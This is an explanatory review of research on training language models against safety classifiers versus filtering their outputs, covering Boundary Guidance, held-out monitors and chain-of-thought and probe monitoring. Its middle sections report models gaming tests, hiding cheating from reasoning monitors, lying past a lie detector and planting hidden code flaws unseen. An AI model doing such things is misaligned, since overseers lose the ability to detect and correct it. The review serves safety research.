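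The system then gets the larger of the two values, $U(t) = \max\{U_0(t), U_1(t)\}$, which is lowest at the threshold. The value of showing an answer never increases as the score rises, so below the threshold it is at least as high as at the threshold. The value of rejecting never decreases as the score rises, so the same is true of rejecting above the threshold. Since the two values are equal at the threshold, no other score can give the system less.

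The theorem allows the value to stay flat, and this matters for the upper side. Take some invented values: showing a harmless answer is worth 1, showing a harmful one costs 4, and a refusal is worth 0. If the score is an accurate probability of harm, then

$$U_0(t) = (1-t) - 4t = 1 - 5t, \qquad U_1(t) = 0.$$

The best threshold is 0.2. The system's value falls from 1 at a score of zero to 0 at the threshold, and stays there at higher scores. The generator should therefore lower its answers' scores, but raising them gains nothing. Raising them would help only if rejecting an answer were more valuable for worse text. That assumption is hard to justify for a single prompt, because the user gets the same refusal whatever the filter discarded.

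The example also shows that the best threshold needn't be 0.5, the value that Ball and Haupt use. According to *Safety-Flag* (2026), a comparison of classifiers, even the choice of classifier depends on how harmful misses are relative to false alarms and on how common harmful text is.

### The reward

Boundary Guidance adds the distance from the threshold to the usefulness score:

$$R(x,y) = u(x,y) + |t(x,y) - 0.5|.$$

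The table compares this reward with two penalties for three possible answers to one request, again with invented scores. The pass/fail penalty subtracts 1 if the filter rejects the answer.

| Answer | $u$ | $t$ | Pass/fail penalty | Score penalty, $u - t$ | Boundary Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly safe guidance | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 1.07 |
| Borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
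| Clearly unsafe instructions | 0.9 | 0.98 | −0.10 | −0.08 | 1.38 |

The pass/fail penalty favours the borderline answer, which is the drift that Ball and Haupt describe. Their reward, Boundary Guidance, ranks that answer last. But the score penalty also ranks the safe answer above the borderline one. Below the threshold, $|t - 0.5|$ equals $0.5 - t$, so Boundary Guidance and the score penalty differ only by a constant and rank answers identically. Above the threshold, they rank answers differently because Boundary Guidance gives a higher reward to text that is more obviously harmful.

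In this example, the clearly unsafe instructions score highest. The filter would block them and the user would see a refusal, but $u$ still credits the generator for how useful the blocked text would have been.

### What the experiment found

Ball and Haupt trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2. They used 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreak attempts, 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. The generator wrote up to 96 tokens per answer. Llama Guard 2 supplied $t$ during training and acted as the filter in the tests, while a separate reward model supplied $u$.

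GPT-4.1 then judged what users would see, rating harmfulness from 0 to 3 and helpfulness from 1 to 4. A blocked answer got the lowest mark on both scales. To find out which part of the reward mattered, Ball and Haupt also trained generators on usefulness alone and on distance from the threshold alone. Each cell gives harmfulness, then helpfulness:

| Generator | Before training | Boundary Guidance | Usefulness alone | Distance alone |
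|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27, 2.13 | 0.17, 2.26 | 0.15, 2.38 | 0.01, 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19, 2.72 | 0.04, 2.75 | 0.03, 2.76 | 0.03, 2.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07, 2.63 | 0.04, 2.66 | 0.11, 2.65 | 0.01, 2.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14, 2.77 | 0.03, 2.71 | 0.05, 2.79 | 0.05, 2.80 |

Boundary Guidance reduced harmfulness in all four systems. Helpfulness rose significantly for the smallest Qwen model and for Gemma, and the small drop for the largest model was not statistically significant.

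However, training for usefulness alone did about as well on the two larger Qwen models and better on the smallest. The distance term clearly helped only Gemma, whose answers became more harmful when it was trained for usefulness alone. The experiment shows that training improved these filtered systems, but gives much weaker evidence that distance from the threshold was the reason.

Rewarding only distance from the borderline worked well on the three larger models, even though a clearly unsafe answer earns the same reward as a clearly safe one. All of the generators had already been instruction-tuned, so the nearest way to get away from the borderline was probably to answer safely or refuse. The smallest model learned to refuse nearly everything.

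Training also had little borderline text to remove. Before training, 87% of the 7B model's answers to jailbreak prompts already scored below 0.1 or above 0.9, and training raised this to 97%. A generator whose answers had drifted to the filter's threshold would be a better test of the method.

The results also varied with the algorithm and the judge. With PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, training on distance alone barely changed the 7B model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the generators trained on distance alone, harmfulness still fell in every case, but helpfulness rose only for the largest model and fell for the other three. Ball and Haupt did each training run only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

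### Prompt mix and classifier strength

The averages don't show that Boundary Guidance made the 7B model less helpful on openly harmful requests. Its helpfulness on these fell from 2.87 to 2.69, while its harmfulness fell from 0.42 to 0.09. On ordinary prompts, its helpfulness rose slightly, from 3.55 to 3.61. A developer's results would therefore depend on what its users ask. About 62% of the prompts in this experiment were jailbreaks or harmful questions, far more than a typical chatbot would receive.

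When training the 7B model on distance alone, Ball and Haupt also added 1,970 prompts containing long passages from Wikipedia. The gain in helpfulness grew from 0.03 to 0.07, but the reduction in harmfulness shrank from 0.17 to 0.10.

Weaker classifiers made the trade-off worse. With the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, harmfulness fell from 0.46 to 0.11 and helpfulness from 2.99 to 2.10. With the 125-million-parameter Granite Guardian, harmfulness fell from 0.50 to 0.14 and helpfulness from 3.02 to 2.71. Ball and Haupt suggest that the method needs a classifier of some minimum strength. Size can't be the whole explanation, since helpfulness fell more with the larger of these two classifiers.

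### If the filter is missing or replaced

A generator that writes clearly unsafe text is safe only while something catches that text. Ball and Haupt rated every system with its filter in place, so their scores can't show what users would see if the filter failed or someone deleted it from an open model. Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and their co-authors (2026) use proofs based on cryptographic assumptions to conclude that external filters alone can't make a model safe.

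One of Ball and Haupt's own variants suggests that encouraging unsafe text is risky even with the filter running. It classified each prompt and rewarded safer answers to the safe ones. For unsafe prompts it rewarded more unsafe answers, which the filter was supposed to block. The filter blocked 305 of the 14B model's answers instead of 33, but harmfulness rose from 0.14 to 0.27 because the generator complied more often and the filter missed some of the resulting answers. In one answer that passed the filter, the model wrote that it would be "delighted" to help the user cheat in a maths exam.

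Replacing the filter raises a different problem, which Ball and Haupt leave for future work. The distance term depends on what a particular classifier's scores mean, and this varies a lot. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. For Llama Guard 2, the gap averaged 23.2 percentage points over four sets of answers. On one test, it ranged from 5.8 points for answers by an early Qwen model to 39.4 for those by the Zephyr model.

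Some newer classifiers would provide almost no training signal. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores are zero or one. Nearly every answer would therefore earn the full 0.5 for distance, including those the classifier misclassified.

### If the filter is wrong with confidence

Like an ordinary penalty, the distance term favours harmful text that the filter confidently passes. If the filter passes a harmful answer with a score of 0.45, training rewards the generator for lowering the score further, whether by making the answer safer or by making it look safer. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method could increase harms of this kind.

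Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, studied these errors in Jev, a commercial safety classifier. On a test with human labels, Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful answers with at least 93% confidence. It never flagged a harmless answer with that much confidence. Switching classifiers would help only partly, because Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30 answers. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, it would have missed about three.

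Lee and colleagues then trained generators against Jev and used a different classifier to count the harmful answers that Jev confidently passed. When the reward was pass/fail, with a cutoff of 0.5, these answers increased in both runs. This pass/fail training is close to what Ball and Haupt warn about, but the additional harmful answers scored far from the threshold, where Boundary Guidance would reward them too.

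When the reward was instead one minus Jev's probability of harm, the amount of harmful text confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, although in most runs it made up a growing share of the remaining harmful text. With a helpfulness term added, this reward cut the rate of successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 28.7% to at most 3.3%. Below the threshold, the reward gives the generator the same incentive as Boundary Guidance, but it does not reward clearly unsafe text. A developer worried about drift could therefore start by replacing a pass/fail penalty with one based on the score.

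A generator can also learn to misbehave in ways the classifier doesn't detect. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on number puzzles. The model could cheat in three ways, and a monitor detected only one of them. After training with a penalty for flagged answers, the model never used the detectable trick but cheated in another way about 26% of the time, so the monitor was no longer useful as an independent check.

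Their alternative still uses the monitor during training, but not to compute the reward. They add two sets of new parameters to the model, and answers that the monitor flags can change only one set, which they delete after training. The remaining model almost never cheated in any of the three ways, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

### Training the filter and the generator together

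Boundary Guidance changes the generator and leaves the filter as it is. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train both the generator and a feedback model that replaces the filter. In their system, WaltzRL, the feedback model checks whether the generator's first answer is unsafe or refuses without good reason. If so, it explains what to change, and the generator tries again.

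The generator earns a reward of 1 for an answer that is safe and not an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model earns the generator's reward after the advice minus its reward before, provided the feedback model judged the first attempt correctly. It therefore earns 1 for advice that turns a bad answer into a good one and −1 for advice that spoils a good answer. The feedback model first trains with the generator frozen, because the generator later makes too few mistakes for the feedback model to learn from. The two models then train together.

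The team started both models from Llama-3.1-8B and averaged the results over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless prompts:

| System | Unsafe answers to attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original generator, with Llama Guard 4 as a filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Generator trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Generator trained alone, with the same filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
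| Feedback model trained, generator frozen | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| Both trained together | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The last two rows provide the best evidence for joint training, because both systems can revise an answer but only one also trained its generator. The comparison with Llama Guard is less direct, because a filter that can only block cannot reduce over-refusal, however well it fits its generator. On ordinary instructions the feedback model intervened only 6.7% of the time, so most answers needed no second attempt. But a language model supplied the labels for both rewards, so both models could learn to repeat its mistakes.

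Joint training also ties the feedback model to one generator. The team suggests developing a feedback model that works with many generators. Pandya, Bland and colleagues took that approach with AI agents in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026). They trained a filter to spot actions that would lead to trouble and substitute safer ones. In simulated driving and online shopping, the filter kept agents from crashing or going bankrupt while they still did their tasks. A developer can put it around any generator without retraining the generator.

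## The view that the classifier should be kept out of training

Boundary Guidance trains the generator on the scores of the same classifier that will later check its answers. Some AI safety researchers would avoid this even if the first results looked good, because the developer also needs the classifier to find out whether training has worked. Once training rewards a low score, the developer can no longer tell from the score alone whether the generator has stopped writing the unwanted text or has learned to evade the classifier. A classifier kept out of training can help the developer tell which, and it can still serve as the filter.

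*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes several versions of this view, some stricter than others. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would let developers train on a model's final output but never on the tools they use to inspect how it got there. He calls training on those tools "the most forbidden technique". John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects to training on outputs as well, because it also rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find.

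### How a lower score can mean more bad text

Suppose 90% of a generator's answers to some kind of request are harmless, but the classifier scores them at 0.2 because the subject is sensitive. Another 8% are bad answers that it scores at 0.9. The last 2% are bad answers that it scores at 0.02, lower than the harmless ones. These figures are invented, but Lee and colleagues found confident misses of this sort in a commercial classifier.

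A filter with a threshold of 0.5 passes 92 answers in every 100, of which two are bad. Now suppose the developer trains the generator instead, with a penalty of $\lambda t$ for a score of $t$ and a pull of strength $\beta$ towards the original. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{-\lambda t/\beta}$ and rescales the total to 1:

| Strength of training, $\lambda/\beta$ | Average score | Bad share of all answers | Bad share of answers that pass the filter |
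|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.25 | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 44.9% | 44.9% |

Gentle training halves the share of bad answers, because the answers with a score of 0.9 disappear first. Stronger training then shifts probability from the harmless answers to the bad ones the classifier misses. The average score improves at every step, so a developer who tracked only that number would think training was going well when nearly half the answers were bad.

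The harm here comes from prohibited answers that the classifier misses and scores lower than harmless text. If the penalty depended only on whether an answer passed or failed, ideal training would not change the relative odds of accepted answers, and the last column would stay at 2.2%.

### Testing models without training them on the test

The same reasoning applies to choosing between whole models. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, Matt MacDermott imagines a developer with many ideas for training an AI system, only 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developer intends. The developer has a test that passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

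If the developer trains one model after another and keeps the first that passes, the probability of alignment rises from 10% to 50%. But if the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, and a small change to the weights can make a failing misaligned model pass, MacDermott expects the probability to stay at about 10%, though he grants that this isn't a mathematical result.

His analogy is a donor who wants to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If she stops strangers and asks them to translate a phrase, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But if she puts the phrase on a poster one street earlier, she may pay someone who looked it up on the way.

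Selecting models this way is expensive because, with these numbers, only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs between five and six full training runs on average. The attempts may also share a flaw, in which case each failure makes the next one more likely. A weak test adds little. MacDermott notes that if 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned.

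*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that the final odds are the product of two quantities:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}.$$

Training on a test can make the test worthless and still give a better result overall if it raises the share of aligned models enough. For MacDermott's good test, the share would have to rise from 10% to more than 50%. For his weak test, it would only have to rise from 1% to more than 2%. Including a classifier in the training reward therefore risks the most when the classifier is good.

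*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* asks when training makes hidden failures less likely. Let $A$ be the share of possible models that are aligned, $W$ the share whose misbehaviour the monitor can detect, and $S$ the share whose misbehaviour it can't. If training only removes the detectable kind, the undetectable share grows from $S$ to $S/(A+S)$. Let $R$ be the factor by which training also improves the ratio of $A$ to $S$, by teaching something more general than the monitor's verdicts. The undetectable share falls only if

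$$R > 1 + \frac{W}{A}.$$

Suppose 70% of models behave well, 20% misbehave detectably and 10% misbehave undetectably. Removing the detectable models raises the undetectable share to 12.5%, and $R$ must exceed 1.29 to prevent an increase. The required $R$ rises with the amount of misbehaviour the monitor finds. Total misbehaviour still falls in this example, from 30% to 12.5%, but a developer with a filter gains less than this drop suggests, because the filter would have caught much of the detectable misbehaviour anyway.

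Nobody knows $R$ in advance, but the post suggests estimating it by training against some monitors and testing with others. A commenter doubted that developers have enough independent monitors to do this, and warned that a company will find it easy to announce success once it has disabled its clearest measurement. The post's author replied that it makes sense to train on the cases the monitor finds when failures are frequent and each does little harm.

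### If the generator and classifier know the same things

Redwood Research gave a reason to expect little evasion in 2022, when it explained why it had not trained a model to write injuries that its classifier would miss. It argued that a generator and a classifier built from the same pretrained model start with roughly the same knowledge. If the generator can reliably write some kind of injury, it has learned what such injuries are like. Given equivalent training data, the classifier should have been able to learn that they are injuries, and so should not miss them.

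Redwood found this argument convincing enough that it did not try the experiment. Its two models differed in origin and size, so the project does not test the argument. Redwood later added a note to the post expressing doubt, and that doubt applies to this argument too.

The words "given equivalent training data" matter most. A fixed classifier has learned only from old text, while a generator in reinforcement learning can try thousands of new answers against it. To keep up, the classifier would need correct labels for those new answers. Its training must also get it to use the information in the underlying model. That model may represent the fact that a sentence implies a death, while the classifier built on it responds mainly to words like "blood".

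Trial and error can also lead a generator to text that the classifier misses, without any deliberate evasion. Redwood's argument is therefore more convincing for a classifier that the developer keeps retraining on the generator's latest output than for a fixed one.

### Training against a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested a case in which the classifier and the generator did share an origin. Their lie detector read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, and they trained a generator from the same model.

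Cundy and Gleave wrote 65,000 examples with the help of larger language models. Each one lists some facts, asks a question about them, and supplies a truthful answer and a lie. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant can admit or deny that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. They trained the detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. In these labels, a missed lie scored 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a caught lie −1.

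The generator could therefore earn most by lying undetected. That makes this a harsher test than much ordinary safety training, in which the bad answer isn't always the more attractive one. These are the results for three of the generators, on 100 questions:

| Training method | Lies that the detector caught | Generator's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
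| DPO | 82% | 15% |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the generator writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. With GRPO, the outcome changed abruptly at a detection rate of about 70%. Below that rate, more than 85% of the generator's answers were lies, and nearly all of them got past the detector. DPO trains on fixed pairs of answers, so the generator gets no feedback on which of its own lies would pass. With DPO, it lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

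Lowering the classifier's threshold raised the share of lies it caught from 68% to about 91%, while the share of truthful answers it wrongly flagged rose only from 0.1% to 1%. A developer who trains on a classifier may therefore want a lower threshold for training than for filtering.

The detector still provided some evidence of lying after training, which goes against the strictest version of the held-out view. Most lies from the generator that lied 93% of the time scored just low enough to pass, but many scored well above truthful answers. This is the drift towards the threshold that Ball and Haupt predicted. A lower threshold would have exposed many of these lies, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

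However, when Cundy and Gleave used a more accurate reward model, the generator usually lied more at the same detection rate. They also think that, with the better detectors, GRPO produced honest generators partly because undetected lies were too rare for the reward model to learn to reward them. A larger model might learn this from fewer examples, though models from 1 to 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

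The experiment shows that a shared origin doesn't prevent evasion. It doesn't refute Redwood's argument, though, because the detector was a simple formula applied to one layer of the model, and Cundy and Gleave didn't retrain the detector on the generator's new lies.

### Training against a model's written reasoning

A monitor can also read a model's written reasoning, called a chain of thought, for signs that the model plans to misbehave. OpenAI's Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of penalising these signs in training, using coding tasks on which a model could cheat by making the tests pass without writing working code. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts that the model kept cheating but no longer made it obvious in its reasoning, which removed the evidence the monitor had used to catch it.

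The study's design made this outcome more likely, because the monitor read the model's reasoning but not its actions, such as its edits to the code. Baker and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning. Josh Levy, commenting on the study, argued that it made changing the written reasoning easier for the model than solving the task honestly, and that a monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions might have led to honest work.

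An experiment with Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives this some support. Anthropic trained the model to insert hidden flaws in code without alerting a monitor. The model learned to use its reasoning to succeed more often against a monitor that read only the code, and against one that also read the reasoning, but it couldn't do so against both at once. The result is encouraging for developers who train on several different classifiers, though it shows only that one 2025 model failed to find a way around this pair of monitors.

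The effect also depends on what the rest of the reward encourages. Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, divide the reward into a part for the final output and a part for the reasoning. In their experiments, reasoning became harder to monitor when the two parts conflicted. For example, a reward for cheating conflicts with a penalty for mentioning it, while a reward for clear prose usually creates no such conflict.

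OpenAI's policy is not to grade a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. Its paper *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* explains that a model has no incentive to disguise reasoning that training never punishes. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that OpenAI accidentally broke this policy by letting graders see the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The investigation found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

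Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes one such effect. If a model revealed a misaligned goal in about 1.5 of every 10,000 training episodes, and the grader marked it down only in those, the model could learn to leave that goal out of its reasoning and otherwise reason as before. A general monitorability score would then not change. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought this unlikely.

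Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, one technical error that affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 went unnoticed for a long time. Developers evidently need engineering work as well as a policy to keep a monitor out of training.

Training can change a model's reasoning even if the developer never grades that reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model trained to give safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning also tends to precede safe-looking answers, so rewarding the answers reinforces the reasoning. Keeping a monitor out of training therefore protects it less if it reads text closely connected to what training rewards.

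### Training against activation probes

Mowshowitz's rule also forbids training on activation probes. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thinks it is too early for such a ban. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that only experiments can show which stand-ins are safe to use. He accepts that developers may need probes as a "test set" for auditing models, but doubts that anyone has yet shown probes are reliable enough for that.

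*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) supplies some of the missing experiments. The researchers used probes as the only safety signal. To study harmful answers, they started with two models that generally complied with harmful requests, a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and Mistral 7B. At each step the generator wrote some answers, and a probe gave each token $i$ a score $z_i$, positive for harmful text. For a single probe and $n$ tokens, training minimised

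$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\, 1 + z_i) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The first term reaches zero when every token scores −1 or lower. The KL term keeps the generator's answers to ordinary instructions close to those of the original model.

With a fixed probe, the first term fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The generator's activations had crossed the probe's boundary, but it still gave harmful answers. When the researchers instead updated the probe after every step, by running its labelled examples through the changed generator, harmfulness fell substantially with little loss of general ability. In a separate experiment on honesty, updated probes raised Qwen3-14B's score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

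Nanda had worried most about probes that the developer keeps updating. He thought they would make training more effective but might leave the model with activations no probe could read. Updating the probes did make training more effective, but new probes fitted to the trained models could still read their activations. The researchers measured how often these new probes scored a random harmful example above a random harmless one. The rate was 85–90%, compared with 88–89% before training. For dishonesty, it was 98–99%, compared with 99%.

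These rates come from new examples of the same kind as the probe's training data. They show that the models still represent the difference between harmful and harmless text, but a developer also needs to know whether a probe would catch the few harmful answers that a trained model still gives.

The training also taught some odd behaviour. The models that had stopped giving harmful answers explicitly refused at most 1% of the time. Instead, they often produced empty placeholders or garbled text, or misread the request. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, interpreting "bomb" as slang for delicious. A low probe score rules out some answers but doesn't specify how the model should respond instead. After the honesty training, by contrast, answers stayed coherent and relevant.

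### Train on one classifier and test with another

The simplest compromise is to use some classifiers for training and keep the rest for testing. Cundy and Gleave recommend additional held-out monitoring even when the training conditions are favourable. The probe experiments suggest that a newly fitted probe can serve as the held-out monitor.

Keeping some good classifiers out of training means they can't be used as training signals, and it helps only to the extent that their errors differ from those of the classifier used in training. After training, most of the remaining bad answers are ones that the training classifier misses, and a held-out classifier may find those difficult too. In Lee and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 missed half of the harmful answers that the other classifier had confidently passed. Suppose a held-out classifier normally misses 10% of bad answers but misses half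 of these, and it finds ten in a sample. An estimate based on its normal miss rate would be about 11 bad answers, but the true number would be about 20.

A held-out classifier also becomes less reliable as a check if the developer keeps adjusting the training until it stops finding problems, because those adjustments select for problems it misses. MacDermott thinks this happens much more slowly than when training optimises the classifier's score directly, since machine learning researchers routinely reuse validation tests with only modest trouble.

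### Limit how far training can go

A developer can also use a stronger KL penalty to keep the generator close to the original model. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment with a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a sufficiently strong penalty brought lying close to zero. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the penalty mattered much less.

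The method relies on the original model being fairly good, as Cundy and Gleave's was. It also limits what else the generator can learn, and they note that developers of reasoning models have been using ever weaker KL penalties. In the invented example above, moderate training reduced the share of bad outputs and further training raised it, but the developer would need an independent measurement to know when to stop.

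A KL penalty may also make monitoring harder. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model trained with a KL penalty gave reasoning that didn't match what it did, while the one trained without it reasoned openly about cheating. This is weak evidence because there was only one run of each kind.

### Use flagged cases to find the cause

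The developer can also look for the cause of each flagged answer. If a model cheats because a coding task has a faulty test, the developer can fix the test. If several bad answers share a cause, the developer can write a principle that covers them and teach it by deliberative alignment. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* considers this less likely to produce hidden misbehaviour than a penalty, because the training describes good behaviour instead of rewarding whatever avoids detection.

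Finding and fixing the cause of each failure is slower than adding a term to the reward. Someone has to diagnose each failure, some failures have no single cause to fix, and the flagged cases may not resemble those the classifier misses. Discarding flagged answers from the training data is quicker, but the overview cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model trained on another model's answers still learned to cheat after the researchers removed the examples of cheating.

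## Which is safer when both use the same classifier

In theory, a developer can filter a generator's outputs with a classifier or train the generator on the classifier's pass/fail verdicts and get the same safety, because ideal training reproduces the filtered distribution, including the unsafe outputs the classifier misses. In practice, training could be less safe than filtering if the generator fails to learn everything the classifier flags, or safer if it learns something more general. A fair test would use the same classifier both ways on the same generator and have someone else judge the outputs. Few experiments do all of this, and in the clearest one, from 2020, the filter was safer.

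### Why the classifier can't be the judge

Running a filter's classifier again on the answers that passed will flag none of them, however many are bad. In the invented example of 10,000 outputs, it would again miss all 20 bad answers among the 9,330 that passed.

The same classifier can't fairly grade a generator trained on its scores either, since a good grade may only reflect learned evasion.

In 2020, Xu and colleagues warned against using the same classifier to filter a chatbot's outputs and to grade its safety. They added that grading with a different classifier only partly solves the problem, because the grade then depends largely on how similar the two classifiers are. If both miss the same kinds of insult, a filtered chatbot looks safer than it is. Xu and colleagues recommended using only human judges for filtered systems. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language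 Models* (2025) still uses one classifier both to replace harmful outputs and to compute the safety metrics.

Even a fully independent classifier measures safety poorly when bad answers are rare, because most of the answers it flags are harmless. In the same invented example, 2% of the outputs were bad and about 27% of the classifier's flags were correct. If only 0.2% had been bad, 3.5% of its flags would have been correct. A developer who uses it to compare two fairly safe systems is mostly comparing how often it flags their harmless answers.

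### The 2020 chatbot test

Both of the Facebook researchers' chatbots responded to unsafe content by changing the subject. The filtered chatbot used its classifier to detect that content, while the trained one relied on what it had learned from the altered examples.

To test them, the team used 180 conversations in which paid volunteers had tried to goad various chatbots into saying something offensive. Each system continued the same conversations, and three people judged every reply. The original generator gave acceptable replies 55.0% of the time. The researchers tried two classifiers both ways and a third only as a filter:

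| Classifier | Acceptable replies, generator trained with it | Acceptable replies, used as a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 75.6% | 87.2% |
| Basic, plus automatically labelled text | 78.3% | 83.9% |
| Basic, plus adversarial conversations | not tested | 94.4% |

The filter did better than training with both classifiers that allow a comparison. With the basic classifier, the difference was 21 replies out of 180, which is unlikely to be due to chance. With the second, it was 10 replies, which could well be due to chance. Training achieved 64% of the filter's improvement with the basic classifier and 81% with the second.

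The 94.4% shows that a better classifier helps, but not that filtering is safer than training, because nobody trained a generator with that classifier. The classifier also had an advantage in this test because it was trained on conversations collected in the same way as the test conversations.

The filter was safer without spoiling ordinary conversation. In normal chats with people, the filter with the basic classifier changed the subject in 2.6% of replies, and the generator trained with that classifier never did. Judges were asked which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time, and they showed no significant preference between the original and either of these two.

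Training looked much better under automatic grading. Xu and colleagues gave the chatbots 2,000 conversations from Reddit and ran an older classifier over the replies. It flagged 10.0% of the original generator's replies and only 0.9% of the trained generator's, but the trained generator had changed the subject in 66% of its replies. Another version, trained to change the subject from the start of pretraining, did so 97% of the time, which reduced the flagged share to 0.1%. Human judges ranked the two trained generators in the opposite order, accepting 75.6% of the first one's replies in the adversarial test and 68.3% of the second one's.

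The researchers could control how cautious the trained generator was by adjusting how often the altered examples appeared in its training. At the lowest setting they reported, the older classifier flagged 7.5% of the generator's replies to Reddit conversations, and the generator changed the subject in 0.2% of them. Adjusting this setting is like adjusting a filter's threshold, except that the developer has to retrain the generator each time.

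Sometimes training worked as intended. When a user wrote that women belong in the home, the original generator agreed, while the trained one proposed talking about Piccadilly Circus. Xu and colleagues still concluded that the training technique had to improve to match the filter. They had trained the generator only to imitate examples, without reinforcement learning.

### A better training method, with a weaker test

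Several of the same researchers improved the method three years later. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used conversations between members of the public and BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta. They used a safety classifier to find the chatbot's unsafe messages, then trained a 3-billion-parameter version to give safe replies instead.

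At first the researchers used the same safe reply everywhere, and the generator began giving it in harmless conversations too. A reward model rated 90.4% of the generator's replies as good before this training and only 39.7% afterwards. The researchers then varied the safe reply so that it named the sensitive subject, and added harmless conversations in which training penalised the generator for giving the safe reply. This brought the figure back to 90.4%. Penalising unsafe messages without supplying a replacement barely improved safety and often made the generator incoherent. The researchers suspected that it had learned what to avoid but had too few examples of what to say instead.

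In the most hostile conversations, the share of replies classified as safe rose from 64.2% for the original 3-billion-parameter model to 99.6% after training. The classifier that graded these replies had also chosen the unsafe examples for training, so the result shows only that the generator learned to produce replies that this classifier labels safe. A human-judged test like the one from 2020 would be needed to show that training had caught up with filtering.

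Crowdworkers did rate a full-size version with 175 billion parameters, trained on replies that the reward model and the classifier had labelled good or bad. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%, but the crowdworkers rated only conversations considered safe, so the improvement is little evidence of how the model would respond to hostile users. Meta also kept a safety classifier running as a filter on the deployed chatbot, as a backup.

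### Removing toxic text or filtering toxic output

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared an output filter with training on filtered data. The DeepMind team trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on web text after removing documents that Perspective API, a widely used commercial classifier, scored as toxic. The strictest cutoff kept 22% of the documents.

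Their output filter used a separate classifier, chosen so that Perspective API wouldn't be both the filter and the judge. The system drew up to four continuations of a prompt and stopped at the first that scored below 0.01. If none did, it showed the one with the lowest score. Perspective API then judged 25 continuations of each prompt. These are the probabilities that at least one of the 25 was toxic:

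| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Strictest data removal | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The figures look high because each prompt had 25 chances to produce something toxic. If each continuation is toxic with probability $r$, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-r)^{25}.$$

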